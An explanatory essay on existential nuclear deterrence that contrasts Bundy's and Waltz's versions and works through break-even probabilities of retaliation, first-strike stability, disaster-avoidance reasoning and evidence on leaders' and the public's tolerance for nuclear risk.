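# Existential deterrence: does any chance of retaliation suffice?

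## What does existential deterrence claim, and who has held it?

Existential deterrence is the idea that nuclear weapons deter simply because they exist. The argument is that a leader considering an attack on a nuclear-armed state cannot rule out nuclear retaliation, and that the mere possibility of losing one city outweighs anything the attack could gain. On this view, the size of each side's arsenal and the details of its war plans matter little. "Existential" here refers to the weapons' existence, not to "existential risk", the usual term for threats to humanity's survival. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, coined the phrase "existential deterrence" in the early 1980s. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz had already published a bolder form of the argument, and later writers have not always distinguished the two.

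### The vocabulary of deterrence

To deter people is to stop them from acting by frightening them. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguishes deterrence from defence. A defender makes an attack hard to carry out, as France hoped to do with the Maginot Line. A deterrer may be unable to stop an attack, but threatens to punish it so severely that the attacker would lose more than it gained. Threats can also push a rival into doing something it would rather not do, which strategists call compellence.

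In a first strike, a state tries to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. A second strike is retaliation with whatever survives. The attacker may act preventively, to cripple a weaker rival before it grows strong, or pre-emptively, to blunt an attack that it believes is coming. Counterforce means aiming at weapons and command systems rather than cities. Waltz recalls that the term was used more narrowly in the 1960s, when a state had a counterforce capability only if, by striking first, it could shrink the enemy's force so far that it would be "reluctantly willing" to accept all the damage the remaining weapons could do. Believers in existential deterrence hold that almost any surviving force, even a small one, could do more damage than the attacker would be willing to accept.

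American planners of that decade demanded much more of a second strike. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wanted to be able to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half to two-thirds of Soviet industry. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, McNamara's staff reckoned that this required the bombers, the land-based missiles and the submarines to each carry the equivalent of 400 megatons. Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, exists when two rivals can each inflict that much damage on the other after absorbing a first strike. Advocates of minimum deterrence think a far smaller force, able to hit a few cities, would be enough. They are recommending what to build, whereas existential deterrence is a claim about why leaders hold back, so a person can accept it and still want a large arsenal.

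### One bomb on one city

Bundy set out the core of the idea in "To Cap the Volcano" (*Foreign Affairs*, October 1969), which is the starting point for *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence* (Boyd 2016). He complained of "an enormous gulf" between what statesmen privately think about the bomb and what analysts assume in simulated wars. Analysts who could describe tens of millions of deaths as "acceptable" damage lived, he thought, in an "unreal world". In the real world, he argued, any choice that cost the country even one city to one hydrogen bomb would look like "a catastrophic blunder" even beforehand. *The Nuclear Seduction* (Schwartz and Derber 1989), a polemic against the preoccupation with arsenals, quotes the rest of the passage, in which ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history" and a hundred on a hundred cities are "unthinkable".

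Bundy was describing how a leader values an outcome. He does not settle in this passage how likely that outcome must be before the leader gives up the attack, or how large a force the other side needs to bring it about. Bundy and Waltz disagree on these two questions.

The idea predates 1969. Schwartz and Derber trace it to the strategist Bernard Brodie, who concluded by 1946 that a margin of nuclear superiority might count for little if each side feared huge devastation. In the 1950s the journalist Richard Rovere imagined ten thousand Russian warheads, with a missile for each, facing ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, and thought the ten bombs would be enough to deter an attack. Albert Wohlstetter quoted the line in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* to attack it. Herbert York, another former senior official, later put the number needed at "one to ten", provided somebody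 rational was in charge.

### The weak version: large forces and an unpredictable war

Bundy introduced the name "existential deterrence" in two essays. "The Bishops and the Bomb", published in The New York Review of Books on 16 June 1983, reviewed the American Catholic bishops' pastoral letter on war and peace and the report of the Scowcroft Commission, a presidential panel on strategic forces. "Existential Deterrence and Its Consequences" followed a year later and was partly a reply to Wohlstetter.

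Bundy argued that deterrence comes from the "terrible and unavoidable uncertainties in any recourse to nuclear war". Schwartz and Derber explain that these uncertainties arise because even a few warheads could destroy the leaders, organisations and communications that a government needs to keep a nuclear war limited. They cite the analyst John Steinbruner, who judged that a war would probably become uncontrollable shortly after the first tens of weapons were used. From then on, dozens or perhaps hundreds of isolated commanders would decide what happened, and nobody can predict what they would do. A clever targeting plan does not remove this doubt, because the plan depends on the command system surviving. Bundy concluded that strategies built around particular weapons and scenarios were worthless.

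Bundy's argument was conditional on each side having "large numbers of thermonuclear weapons" that it could use "even after the strongest possible preemptive attack". He argued that new deployments would leave deterrence essentially unchanged, except for any that might "truly challenge the overall survivability" of one side's forces. In the 1980s both superpowers met this condition by a wide margin. Schwartz and Derber report a study of the arsenals of early 1986 by analysts at the Brookings Institution and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The analysts deliberately favoured the attacker by assuming that all its weapons worked, all its forces were on full alert, and it destroyed every missile silo it aimed at. The attacker still faced roughly 3,000 or more surviving warheads.

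So Bundy rested deterrence on doubt about the course of a war between two states that could both retaliate on an enormous scale, not on doubt about whether the victim would have anything left to fire. His later history of nuclear decisions, *Danger and Survival* (1988), fits this reading. According to the review in The New York Review of Books, Bundy credits the danger of nuclear war, not American superiority, with restraining Khrushchev over Berlin and Cuba. But he also praises Eisenhower for developing weapons that could survive an attack, such as the Polaris submarine, and he describes the smaller Soviet force of 1962 as already "large enough to make any nuclear exchange an obvious catastrophe" for Americans.

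The weak version of existential deterrence holds that once both sides have large forces that can survive an attack, further changes in the nuclear balance make little difference. It leaves open whether a state with a dozen exposed missiles deters anyone.

Both critics and admirers have extended Bundy's claim beyond what he said. Barnett (2001), in *What Deters?*, writes that Bundy's proposition implied that small nuclear forces could ensure deterrence, but that does not follow from the condition Bundy set. Barnett was mainly criticizing a plan by Admiral Stansfield Turner, a former director of the CIA, which needs a stronger claim than Bundy's. Turner held that the prospect of even one nuclear detonation on American soil deters the United States, and that other states undoubtedly feel the same. He therefore proposed to take the warheads off the missiles, store them at least three hundred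 miles from their launchers, and eventually limit every nuclear power to two hundred warheads.

### The strong version: a low probability of retaliation

Waltz argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to new states would make war less likely. Those states would have small and fairly crude arsenals, so he had to show that such arsenals could deter even a superpower. He claimed that "a low probability of carrying a highly destructive attack home" is enough to deter an attack.

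The first part of the argument is about the physical difficulty of disarming a small nuclear state. An attacker must know that the state has few warheads, exactly how many there are and where, and that nobody will move or fire them before the strike lands. It must also be certain that this knowledge is complete. Waltz thought this certainty was very hard to get. Warheads are small, light and easy to hide, and a state could deploy, say, ten real ones and ten dummies while letting others infer a higher number. He notes that during the Cuban missile crisis the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee the rest.

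Waltz made this argument against Justin Galen, a pseudonymous analyst who had warned in 1979 that the Soviet Union had almost certainly located virtually every Chinese missile and aircraft. Waltz replied that virtually all "is not good enough", because a few missiles might still hit Russian cities and some bombers might get through. He could think of no objective worth risking Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, with no assurance that Moscow would be spared.

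The second part is psychological and concerns whether the victim would fire the weapons that survived. It would gain nothing by destroying the attacker's cities, and it might provoke a further salvo. A ruthless attacker could bet on the victim reasoning this way. Waltz thought the analysis should start with the attacker's decision instead. In a conventional war, a country can sensibly attack if it thinks success is probable. In a nuclear world, it can sensibly attack only if success is assured, because it may lose everything if it fails. The belief that the victim *may* retaliate is therefore enough to deter it. Waltz drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, who had written of "the threat that leaves something to chance": no government can bet heavily on another government staying rational after a nuclear attack.

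An attacker may escape retaliation because the victim's weapons do not survive and get through, or because the victim chooses not to use them. If both are likely, the overall chance of retaliation could be very low. Waltz does not put a number on that chance. He relies on the size of the possible loss, citing what he calls the nuclear logic "by which slight risk of great damage deters".

Even so, Waltz requires slightly more than the mere existence of nuclear weapons. He says a state needs some minimum capability, which he admits nobody can specify precisely. Part of its force must appear able to survive an attack and strike back. Survival must not depend on firing early, on what might be a false alarm, and the weapons must be safe against accidents and unauthorised use. He thinks these requirements are easy to meet. He says that, "given second-strike capabilities", the balance of forces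 does not matter, which sounds much like Bundy. They differ over what counts as a second-strike capability. Bundy had in mind large numbers of weapons left over after the worst attack imaginable, whereas Waltz accepts a handful that the attacker cannot be sure of having found.

Boyd goes further than either, suggesting that any state that could set off a single bomb in an American city may be able to protect itself from American nuclear threats. Because the bomb could arrive months later by ship or truck, he is willing to count fissile material not yet made into a weapon.

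### What the idea implies for buying weapons

The historian Lawrence Freedman examined Bundy's argument in "I Exist; Therefore I Deter" (1988) and called it "immensely seductive". In a passage Barnett quotes, he explains that the argument lets a government judge its forces by "essentially negative criteria". The forces should not be vulnerable, provocative, disruptive to arms control or liable to go off by accident. On this view, if they meet these criteria, it does not matter which weapons the government buys, how many, where it puts them or what it aims them at.

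The criteria are understandably appealing, especially after decades of quarrels over missile numbers, but they give a defence ministry very little guidance. A force of two hundred warheads might meet them, and so might one of twenty thousand. The first criterion, which repeats Bundy's condition about survivability, is also much more demanding than it sounds, because an invulnerable force is expensive to build and has to stay ahead of whatever the other side invents to find it.

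Schwartz and Derber accept the implication and take it further than Bundy did. They argue that if deterrence comes from the existence of the weapons, the risk of nuclear war must also be largely independent of the arms race, and even a 90 per cent cut would not reliably change it. They think Bundy is inconsistent because he goes on to call the competition in weapons a growing threat to peace. That seems a little harsh, since he had made an exception for changes that threaten survivability, but the exception covers only a small part of what the superpowers were building.

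Barnett draws the opposite lesson, arguing that because deterrence can fail, the weapons should be numerous and ready, and that a small arsenal at known locations invites an enemy to look for ways to nullify it. Payne (2026) continues the dispute by arguing against what he calls "minimum" or "easy" deterrence. He says that different opponents value different things, some of them in hardened and defended sites, and that the United States needs a larger and more varied arsenal to threaten all of these.

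### Five premises

The full claim is really several claims, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

1. **One nuclear explosion at home is unacceptable.** This is Bundy's sentence of 1969. It has to be true of whichever leader is weighing the attack, and Barnett accuses Turner of simply assuming that foreign leaders share American thresholds of pain.

2. **No attacker can rule it out.** For Bundy this was close to a matter of counting, given the thousands of warheads that would survive. For Waltz it depends on the limits of the attacker's intelligence, which could change with technology.

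3. **A small chance of it is enough.** The strong version stands or falls here. The weak version asks much less, because it starts from a victim that can certainly hit back. Wohlstetter's objection bears on this premise: a leader in desperate straits may think it riskier not to strike.

4. **The balance of forces therefore does not matter.** This is an inference from the other three. If one explosion is too many and any chance of it too high, extra warheads buy nothing. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has disputed the step in a reply to Waltz.

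5. **The effect covers more than nuclear attack.** Waltz believed that deterrence reaches vital interests abroad "more easily than many have thought", and gave Western Europe as his example. He excluded disputed territory, such as the lands Israel had occupied. Barnett denies that existential deterrence can protect allies at all. This premise does not follow from the other four, since a state has to persuade its rival that it would risk its own cities over something less than its survival.

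## When is a small chance of retaliation enough?

Waltz never said how low the probability of retaliation could be and still deter an attack. That threshold depends on what the attacker stands to gain, what it stands to lose, and what it expects to happen if it does nothing.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a leader is considering a first strike on a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker gains G if the rival does not retaliate and loses L if it does. The leader may also expect to lose something by not attacking, such as an ally, a province, or the advantage of striking first in a war that is coming anyway. Call this loss W. Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival retaliates.

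On average, attacking is worth (1 − p)G − pL, and waiting is worth −W. So attacking is better when

(1 − p)G − pL > −W,

which rearranges to

p < (G + W) / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If the chance of retaliation is higher than this, the leader does better to wait.

Let G be 1 and L be 100, so that the loss from retaliation is a hundred times the gain from a clean victory. If the leader loses nothing by waiting (W = 0), the break-even probability of retaliation is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. This is the case Waltz describes, in which a slight risk is enough to deter. If W is 30, the break-even probability rises to 31/101, or about 31 per cent, so the leader should attack even with a one-in-four chance of retaliation. Once W is as large as L, even certain retaliation is no reason to wait, because waiting is at least as bad.

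The size of the prize, G, matters much less than one might expect. It would have to rise from 1 to about 44 to raise the break-even probability from 1 to 31 per cent on its own. Waltz was asking about G when he asked what objective could be worth three Russian cities, but a leader who attacks out of fear is thinking about W.

The calculation assumes that the leader is risk-neutral, so that a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 is as bad to him as losing 1 for certain. Few people would judge the loss of their own cities that way. The economist Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, measured outcomes on a scale that includes the leader's attitude to gambles, so a special dread of catastrophe makes L larger. A leader who does not trust the odds at all is harder to model. Ben-Haim, in an article on how to evaluate deterrence, observes that a planner may choose the option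 that looks worse because its outcome is less uncertain. That would usually favour waiting, but in a crisis a leader may be just as unsure what will happen if he waits.

### Twenty missiles

The chance of retaliation is hard to estimate even in theory. If a state has twenty missiles, each with a 1 per cent chance of surviving an attack independently of the others, the attacker has a 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, chance of destroying them all. That leaves an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. The same twenty missiles would therefore deter a leader who loses nothing by waiting, but not one who expects to lose 30 by waiting. In roughly nine out of ten cases where any missiles survive, only one does, so the attacker faces something close to Bundy's one bomb on one city.

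In practice the missiles are unlikely to survive or fail independently. They may share a design flaw or a radio link, a spy may have sold a map of all the sites, and perhaps only a few people can order a launch. Suppose the attacker also strikes the command system, with a 90 per cent chance of preventing any launch. Retaliation now requires both a surviving missile and a working chain of command, so its probability falls from 18 per cent to 1.8 per cent. That is still enough to deter a leader who loses nothing by waiting. But a loss from waiting of only 0.84 would now be enough to favour attack, compared with 17.4 before.

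Buying more missiles does not help much if the command system is this weak. With 200 missiles and the same assumptions, the chance that at least one survives rises to 87 per cent, but the chance of retaliation is still below 9 per cent. The chance of retaliation can never exceed 10 per cent, however many missiles the state buys.

A government can protect itself against this by authorising commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Slantchev (2014) writes in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lectures, that Soviet commanders in Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis had armed nuclear missiles and could fire them. He also writes that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles during the same crisis so that they could launch them independently. Arrangements like these make retaliation more likely after a strike on the capital, but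 they also increase the chance that somebody will start a nuclear war without the government's permission.

### Wohlstetter and the ten bombers

In his 1958 RAND essay, Wohlstetter objected that Rovere's example of ten bombers was plausible only because it assumed the ten bombs would arrive. He imagined the bombers at ten separate bases, in shelters that would survive anywhere outside the bomb crater. Even then, he put the chance of any one bomber surviving at "on the order of one in a million".

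If that is right, and the bombers' fates are independent, the chance that any of the ten survives is about one in a hundred thousand. With G at 1 and no disadvantage to waiting, L would have to be about 100,000 for such a small chance to deter an attack. Some of the bombers might happen to be in the air when the attack came, but Wohlstetter expected them to do very little damage compared with what Russia had suffered in the past.

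Wohlstetter does not show how he arrived at one in a million, but Rovere's example has ten thousand Soviet missiles against ten bases, or a thousand per bomber, so the order of magnitude is not surprising. Wohlstetter's estimate is a good answer to Rovere but not to Waltz, because it depends on the attacker knowing where the bombers are. Waltz's small nuclear state, with its ten real warheads and ten dummies, is trying to deny the attacker this knowledge, and a thousand missiles are not much use against a site the attacker has not found.

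His broader argument was that survival is only one of six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without too many false alarms and accidents.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Somebody must decide to retaliate, and the order must get through.
4. The weapons must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission.
5. They must get past the enemy's fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
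6. They must destroy their targets in spite of shelters, dispersal and evacuation.

A force that fails at any one of these does not retaliate, so the probabilities multiply. A weapon with an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles has a 33 per cent chance of clearing them all. With a 50 per cent chance at each hurdle, that falls to about 3 per cent.

A force designed to meet one requirement may do worse on another. Wohlstetter expected Polaris submarines to survive an attack well but to have severe problems receiving orders, because the enemy could jam long-distance communications and destroy communication centres. Dispersing weapons under local control protects them from attack but makes accidents more likely. Small missiles are easier to scatter and hide, but they carry fewer decoys and smaller warheads.

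Shelters could affect L as well as p. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the population of a city of 900,000 without shelters. Killing half would take about sixty weapons if the inhabitants had strong blast shelters, and might take over a thousand if they had deep rock shelters.

Wohlstetter also complained that some military commentators trusted deterrence simply because nuclear war is full of uncertainties. "It is important not to confuse our uncertainty with his," he warned. American planners might not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had or how accurate they were, but this would not deter the Soviet leaders, who did know. The attacker can also wait for a day when the defender is doing badly at one of the six hurdles. As a warning, Wohlstetter cited Air Chief Marshal Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, the British commander in the Far East, who told the press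 on 3 December 1941 that there was "a reassuring state of uncertainty in Japan". Less than a week later, Japan attacked Malaya and Pearl Harbor.

So p has to be the attacker's estimate, because existential deterrence depends on the attacker's doubt. If American generals don't know whether their bombers would survive, that doesn't mean anyone in Moscow is unsure. The attacker can also be in doubt when the defender is not, as when a navy is confident that its submarine is safe and the enemy has no way of finding out where it is.

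Wohlstetter also stressed that an attacker must consider the risks of waiting. He called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks" and gave examples of when the Soviet leaders might find it more dangerous not to strike. They might face disastrous defeat in a war on their periphery or a revolt in Eastern Europe that threatened to spread to Russia, or they might fear an American attack. He thought they could in some circumstances expect to lose far fewer people if they struck than the 20 million or more who had died in the Second World War, from which the country had recovered. Historical evidence is needed to judge whether leaders really weigh such losses this way.

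### Would the victim fire?

The victim also has to be willing to use whatever weapons it has left. If the attacker has spared most of the victim's cities and kept hundreds of weapons in reserve, firing the victim's last one or two missiles would invite a second strike that destroys everything the first one spared.

Say the attacker thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the victim would fire anyway. The 18 per cent chance of retaliation from twenty independent missiles then falls to 4.6 per cent, and the 1.8 per cent chance after a strike on the command system falls to about 0.5 per cent. The second figure is below the break-even probability of 1 per cent, so the attack looks worthwhile even to a leader who has nothing to fear from waiting.

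Philosophers have asked whether a sane and decent government could retaliate at all. Kenny (1985) holds in *The Logic of Deterrence* that launching a nuclear war cannot be a rational way to pursue any desirable goal, and it is hard to see why this would change once one's own country was in ruins. Kavka (1987), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, considers a nation that has just suffered an all-out surprise attack. Retaliation would punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but it would also kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout and smoke to destroy the human race. In Kavka's case, the nation knows even before the attack that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

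Kavka argues that a fully rational and moral person cannot intend to do something she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to do. She could pledge to do it, but she would only be trying to form the intention. Forming the intention might be right, since it would probably prevent the attack, yet on this view only someone irrational or less than fully moral, such as a person bent on vengeance, could form it. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, sets out the related criticism that people who are ready to retaliate must somehow fail to see that doing so would be irrational.

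An attacker who was sure that the victim was rational and good could therefore put the chance of retaliation close to zero. But it is hard to be sure of that about a foreign government. Kavka points out that deterrence depends only on what the potential attacker believes, so a bluff will often work. He also borrows Schelling's idea that a small country disposed to resist any invasion, even suicidally, may deter a larger one. An attacker may be unable to tell such a country from one that would give in.

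Still, being vague about one's intentions is not enough. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), thought the common advice to "keep the enemy guessing" could easily go wrong. If the victim will be free to decide after an attack whether to retaliate, the enemy can guess that the victim would prefer not to, particularly if the aggression comes in moderate steps. Refusing to make a firm commitment may confirm that guess.

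In Schelling's view, the doubt about retaliation is genuine when the outcome is partly beyond the victim's control. A government's decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, who has been given authority to act, and whether anybody panics or misreads a message. No attacker can predict all of this. This seems to me the best support for Waltz's claim that an attacker cannot rely on the victim's good sense. But it does not show that the chance of retaliation is high, and the attacker still has to multiply that chance by the chance that some of the victim's weapons survive.

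### The fear of being struck first

In a crisis, waiting may seem dangerous largely because a state fears that the other side is about to attack, and the other side may have the same fear. Schelling compared this to going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has a gun. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

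Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war like this. In his book's version, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0, and being taken by surprise at −0.5, so neither wants a war. He then gave each side some chance of attacking when it should not, because of an accident or a fit of madness, and assumed that both sides knew this chance.

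He found that the two sides' fears do not build on each other. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both can see that waiting is still better, so the risk does not grow. If either side's chance exceeds 50 per cent, the other has reason to strike in self-defence, and both attack at once. More generally, the limit is 1 minus the value of a successful surprise attack, so the more valuable such an attack is, the less fear it takes to set one off.

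The spiral does appear if people respond to fear not by calculating but by becoming nervous, and so more likely to shoot. It can also appear between rational governments that rely on imperfect warning systems. A government that is more afraid of attack will want its system to react to weaker evidence. This makes a war started by a false alarm more likely, which gives the other side a reason to make its own system more sensitive.

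Schelling concluded that a state can sometimes gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault, and argued that if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

Ellsberg worked out how likely an enemy attack has to seem before striking first becomes the better choice. He called this threshold the "critical risk":

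critical risk = (value of peace − value of striking first) / (value of peace − value of being struck first).

The critical risk is a threshold for the chance that the enemy will attack, whereas the break-even probability is a threshold for the chance that the enemy will retaliate. The two are connected because retaliation makes striking first less attractive. Take the twenty missiles again, leaving aside any doubt about the victim's will, and suppose that being struck first is as bad as suffering retaliation, a loss of 100. If the missiles' fates are independent, the critical risk for a state thinking of attacking them is about 17 per cent. If a strike on the command system would probably stop them all, the critical risk is less than 1 per cent, and a leader who saw one chance in a hundred of being attacked would do better to shoot first. Ellsberg noted that when the critical risk is low,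 a first strike could seem a rational response to the ambiguous alarms that any warning system occasionally produces.

His example of a bad purchase was the plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. They would add very little to American retaliation, since the Soviet Union could destroy them on the ground. But they would make an American first strike more damaging, so the Soviet leaders would have more to fear from waiting. Submarines and hardened missiles are better because they can increase the damage an attacker would suffer without greatly improving the owner's first strike.

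Ellsberg rejected something close to the strong version of existential deterrence more than twenty years before Bundy named the idea. He wrote that even the minimal condition that peace should look better than striking first "does not follow automatically from the existence on both sides of nuclear weapons".

Wohlstetter thought that if each side could destroy the other's forces by striking first, the situation would resemble a gun duel in a Western, where not shooting is extraordinarily risky. Slantchev argues that crises became much more stable once both superpowers could strike back after an attack, but that this logic does not apply to a state with a very small force, such as North Korea when he wrote in 2014.

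This is awkward for Waltz, because an exposed arsenal gives the stronger state a reason to hold back, since there is some chance of retaliation, but also a reason to strike quickly, since both states know that the weaker one may have to use its weapons early or lose them. So it matters a lot whether Waltz was right that a small force can easily survive without firing early.

### If the loss is infinite

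Many people would feel that this arithmetic misses Bundy's point. To them, no gain could make up for losing a city to a hydrogen bomb, so L is effectively infinite. The break-even probability would then be zero, and any chance of retaliation would be enough.

This works if waiting is safe. But a leader who waits may be attacked and lose the same city or many more. If waiting carries some chance of the same disaster, W grows along with L. The table below gives the break-even probability for increasing losses, with G still at 1.

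| Loss from retaliation (L) | Waiting costs nothing | Waiting costs 30 | Waiting carries a 30% chance of losing L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 31% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 30% |

In the last column, making the disaster a hundred times worse changes almost nothing. If q is the chance of the same disaster after waiting, then W is qL, and the break-even probability approaches q as L grows. The leader should then attack if doing so makes disaster less likely. If L is infinite and both attacking and waiting carry some risk, the expected loss is infinite either way, so the leader can compare only the probabilities.

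Kavka reached a similar rule by asking whether a superpower should keep its nuclear deterrent. He thought keeping it carried a smaller risk of a graver disaster, nuclear war, while giving it up carried a greater risk of a lesser one, domination by the rival. Seager (1984), in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?*, explains that Kavka did not calculate expected utility because we have some intuitive idea of how the probabilities compare but no reliable figure for the chance of nuclear war. Kavka also rejected maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which would count against deterrence. His alternative, the disaster-avoidance principle, is roughly that when every option risks a disaster and the disasters are comparable in size, one should choose the option that makes disaster least likely. He concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible.

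Kavka used the principle to defend a state's choice to deter, but a state deciding whether to attack can use it too. If a leader in a crisis believes that striking carries a 10 per cent chance of retaliation and waiting carries a 30 per cent chance of an equally terrible attack, the principle favours striking first, at least if he counts only his own country's losses.

McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, starts from a rule similar to Kavka's but reaches the opposite conclusion. He holds that a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely. The rule applies only if the second probability does not rise by much more than the first falls and there are no other serious drawbacks. He therefore prefers unilateral nuclear disarmament by the United States, combined with non-nuclear defence, to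 the deterrence policy of the time.

Part of the disagreement is about how much worse nuclear war is than domination, since McMahan gives great weight to the existence of future generations. But he also thinks there is a significant chance that deterrence will lead to nuclear war within about thirty years, through false alarms, proliferation and the pursuit of first-strike weapons. He concedes that if the chance were very low, there would be little room to reduce it and his argument would be less likely to succeed. The likelihood of nuclear war therefore matters even to someone who thinks it might prevent all future generations from existing.

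For an attacker, the comparison will usually favour waiting. In ordinary times, the chance of being attacked in the next week is far below the 1.8 per cent chance of retaliation in the example, and a leader who waits can change his mind tomorrow. The case for attack becomes stronger if he looks further ahead. Slantchev describes how some Americans discussed a preventive war against the Soviet Union while the United States was ahead, on the grounds that war was inevitable and it was better to fight from a position of strength. A 1 per cent risk of being attacked each year adds up to 26 per cent over thirty years. But attacking helps only if it removes that risk, and a country that destroys one rival's missiles may still face other nuclear-armed rivals and a surviving enemy with strong reasons to rebuild.

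## Would one nuclear explosion be unacceptable to every leader?

The break-even probability depends on how bad retaliation would be. Bundy thought any leader would see the loss of one city as a disaster, but he did not show this. A leader's damage tolerance, the most damage he would accept for a given gain, is hard to observe because no nuclear-armed state has lost a city to a nuclear attack. Boyd tries to infer it for American leaders from what their government does to avoid such an attack.

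### What American policy reveals

Economists call inferring people's tastes from what they buy "revealed preference". Boyd treats security policies as purchases. The United States pays to convert civilian research reactors to low-enriched fuel and to secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union. It has put radiation detectors at nearly 500 border crossings and airports there, and about 1,400 at its own ports. It has confronted North Korea, Iran and Libya over their nuclear programmes, and it invaded Iraq partly because it feared Saddam Hussein was seeking a bomb again.

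Boyd finds the debate over missile defence especially telling because both sides agree about the danger. Richard Perle, a supporter, complained that without defences the United States was vulnerable to anyone who obtained a single missile. The sceptics Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter thought that overthrowing a rogue leader was not worth even a small chance of losing one American or allied city. Boyd concludes that American leaders would find one nuclear explosion at home intolerable.

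He then applies the same standard to an American first strike. Counterterrorism policy treats anybody who has plutonium or highly enriched uranium as a potential nuclear attacker, even without a finished weapon. If that is right, destroying all of an enemy's weapons does not disarm it. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, and Boyd puts China's stock of weapons-grade plutonium at roughly 1.8 tons, enough for more than 200 bombs. Jan Lodal, a former Pentagon official, suggested that a bomb could be smuggled in afterwards on a pleasure boat. The US National Intelligence Council judged that a nuclear attack on the country was more likely to come by means other than a missile, because they are cheaper, easier to acquire and more reliable.

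Boyd admits that the victim might fail to build the bomb or to get it past American searches, but he doubts that the United States could keep up an intense search for months. In the calculation with twenty missiles, if a bomb smuggled in later has even a 2 per cent chance of arriving, the chance of retaliation stays above the 1 per cent that deters a leader who loses nothing by waiting, however well the first strike goes.

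Yet the United States has bought accurate missiles, stealth bombers that can evade air defences, and satellites for tracking mobile launchers. Boyd cites a RAND team's conclusion that, beyond deterring attacks on the country itself, American strategic forces look best suited to pre-emptive strikes on Russian and Chinese weapons. Payne denies that the United States is seeking a disarming first strike. But if Boyd reads the forces correctly, American leaders have bought weapons whose use might lead to several nuclear explosions in their own country, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they would find even one unacceptable.

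Boyd considers two explanations for this. The first is that a president's tolerance for risk depends on the stakes. He would use counterforce weapons only to defend a vital interest, and might then accept a danger that he would never accept in peacetime, whereas nobody gains anything by tolerating nuclear terrorism. Boyd thinks it "strains credulity" that one person could hold such different attitudes. He prefers the second explanation, that one of the attitudes is insincere and that in practice leaders would be too frightened to use their counterforce weapons.

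The explanation from the stakes is stronger than Boyd allows. A parent who sincerely wants to prevent a fire, and fits a smoke alarm, may still run into a burning house to rescue a child. Radiation detectors show that leaders will spend money to make a nuclear explosion less likely, but not what they would refuse to risk to defend an ally or blunt a larger attack. Boyd grants that striking first requires no great tolerance for risk when an enemy attack is imminent, since some damage is coming anyway. If counterforce weapons are meant for that situation, there is no contradiction.

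Iraq is also an awkward example for him, because the fear of a single bomb helped push the US government into war there rather than restraining it. The fear that deters leaders from risking retaliation can also make them afraid to wait while an enemy arms.

A decision about whether to attack would be better evidence than a list of weapons to buy, and Boyd describes one. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy considered a plan for a first strike when, by Boyd's account, the Soviet Union had only eight intercontinental missiles. He was not confident that the strike would destroy them all, and he did not order it. This fits Bundy's premise well, although Soviet bombers and shorter-range missiles could also have devastated Western Europe.

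### Asking Americans to take the risk

In *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?*, Haworth, Sagan and Valentino (2019) put a similar choice to a representative sample of 3,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov. Everyone read a fictional news story in which North Korea had resumed testing a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to the continental United States. In most versions, the US government was considering a large preventive air strike on North Korea's nuclear forces.

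The researchers randomly divided the sample into six groups and varied the details. One group read that a conventional strike had a 90 per cent chance of success. If it failed, North Korea could retaliate only against American troops and South Koreans, killing up to 13,500 Americans and 305,000 South Koreans. Another group read that the same 10 per cent risk extended to three American cities, where a further 300,000 people would die. A third group read that the chance of success was 50 per cent.

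When the chance of success fell from 90 to 50 per cent, the share who preferred to strike dropped from 41 to 23 per cent. Support rose slightly, but not significantly, when three American cities were added to the list of possible targets. Anyone who accepted Bundy's sentence would have expected it to collapse.

Haworth and colleagues suggest that mentioning the cities may have made a North Korean attack seem more likely, and removing the threat more urgent. One respondent compared a 10 per cent chance of retaliation after a strike with a 100 per cent chance of a future attack without one. This is the break-even calculation with enormous harm expected from waiting. The researchers also suspect that some people treated a 90 per cent chance of success as certainty, because several spoke as though the strike would simply remove the danger. If so, those people were not accepting the loss of a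 city, because they did not expect it to happen.

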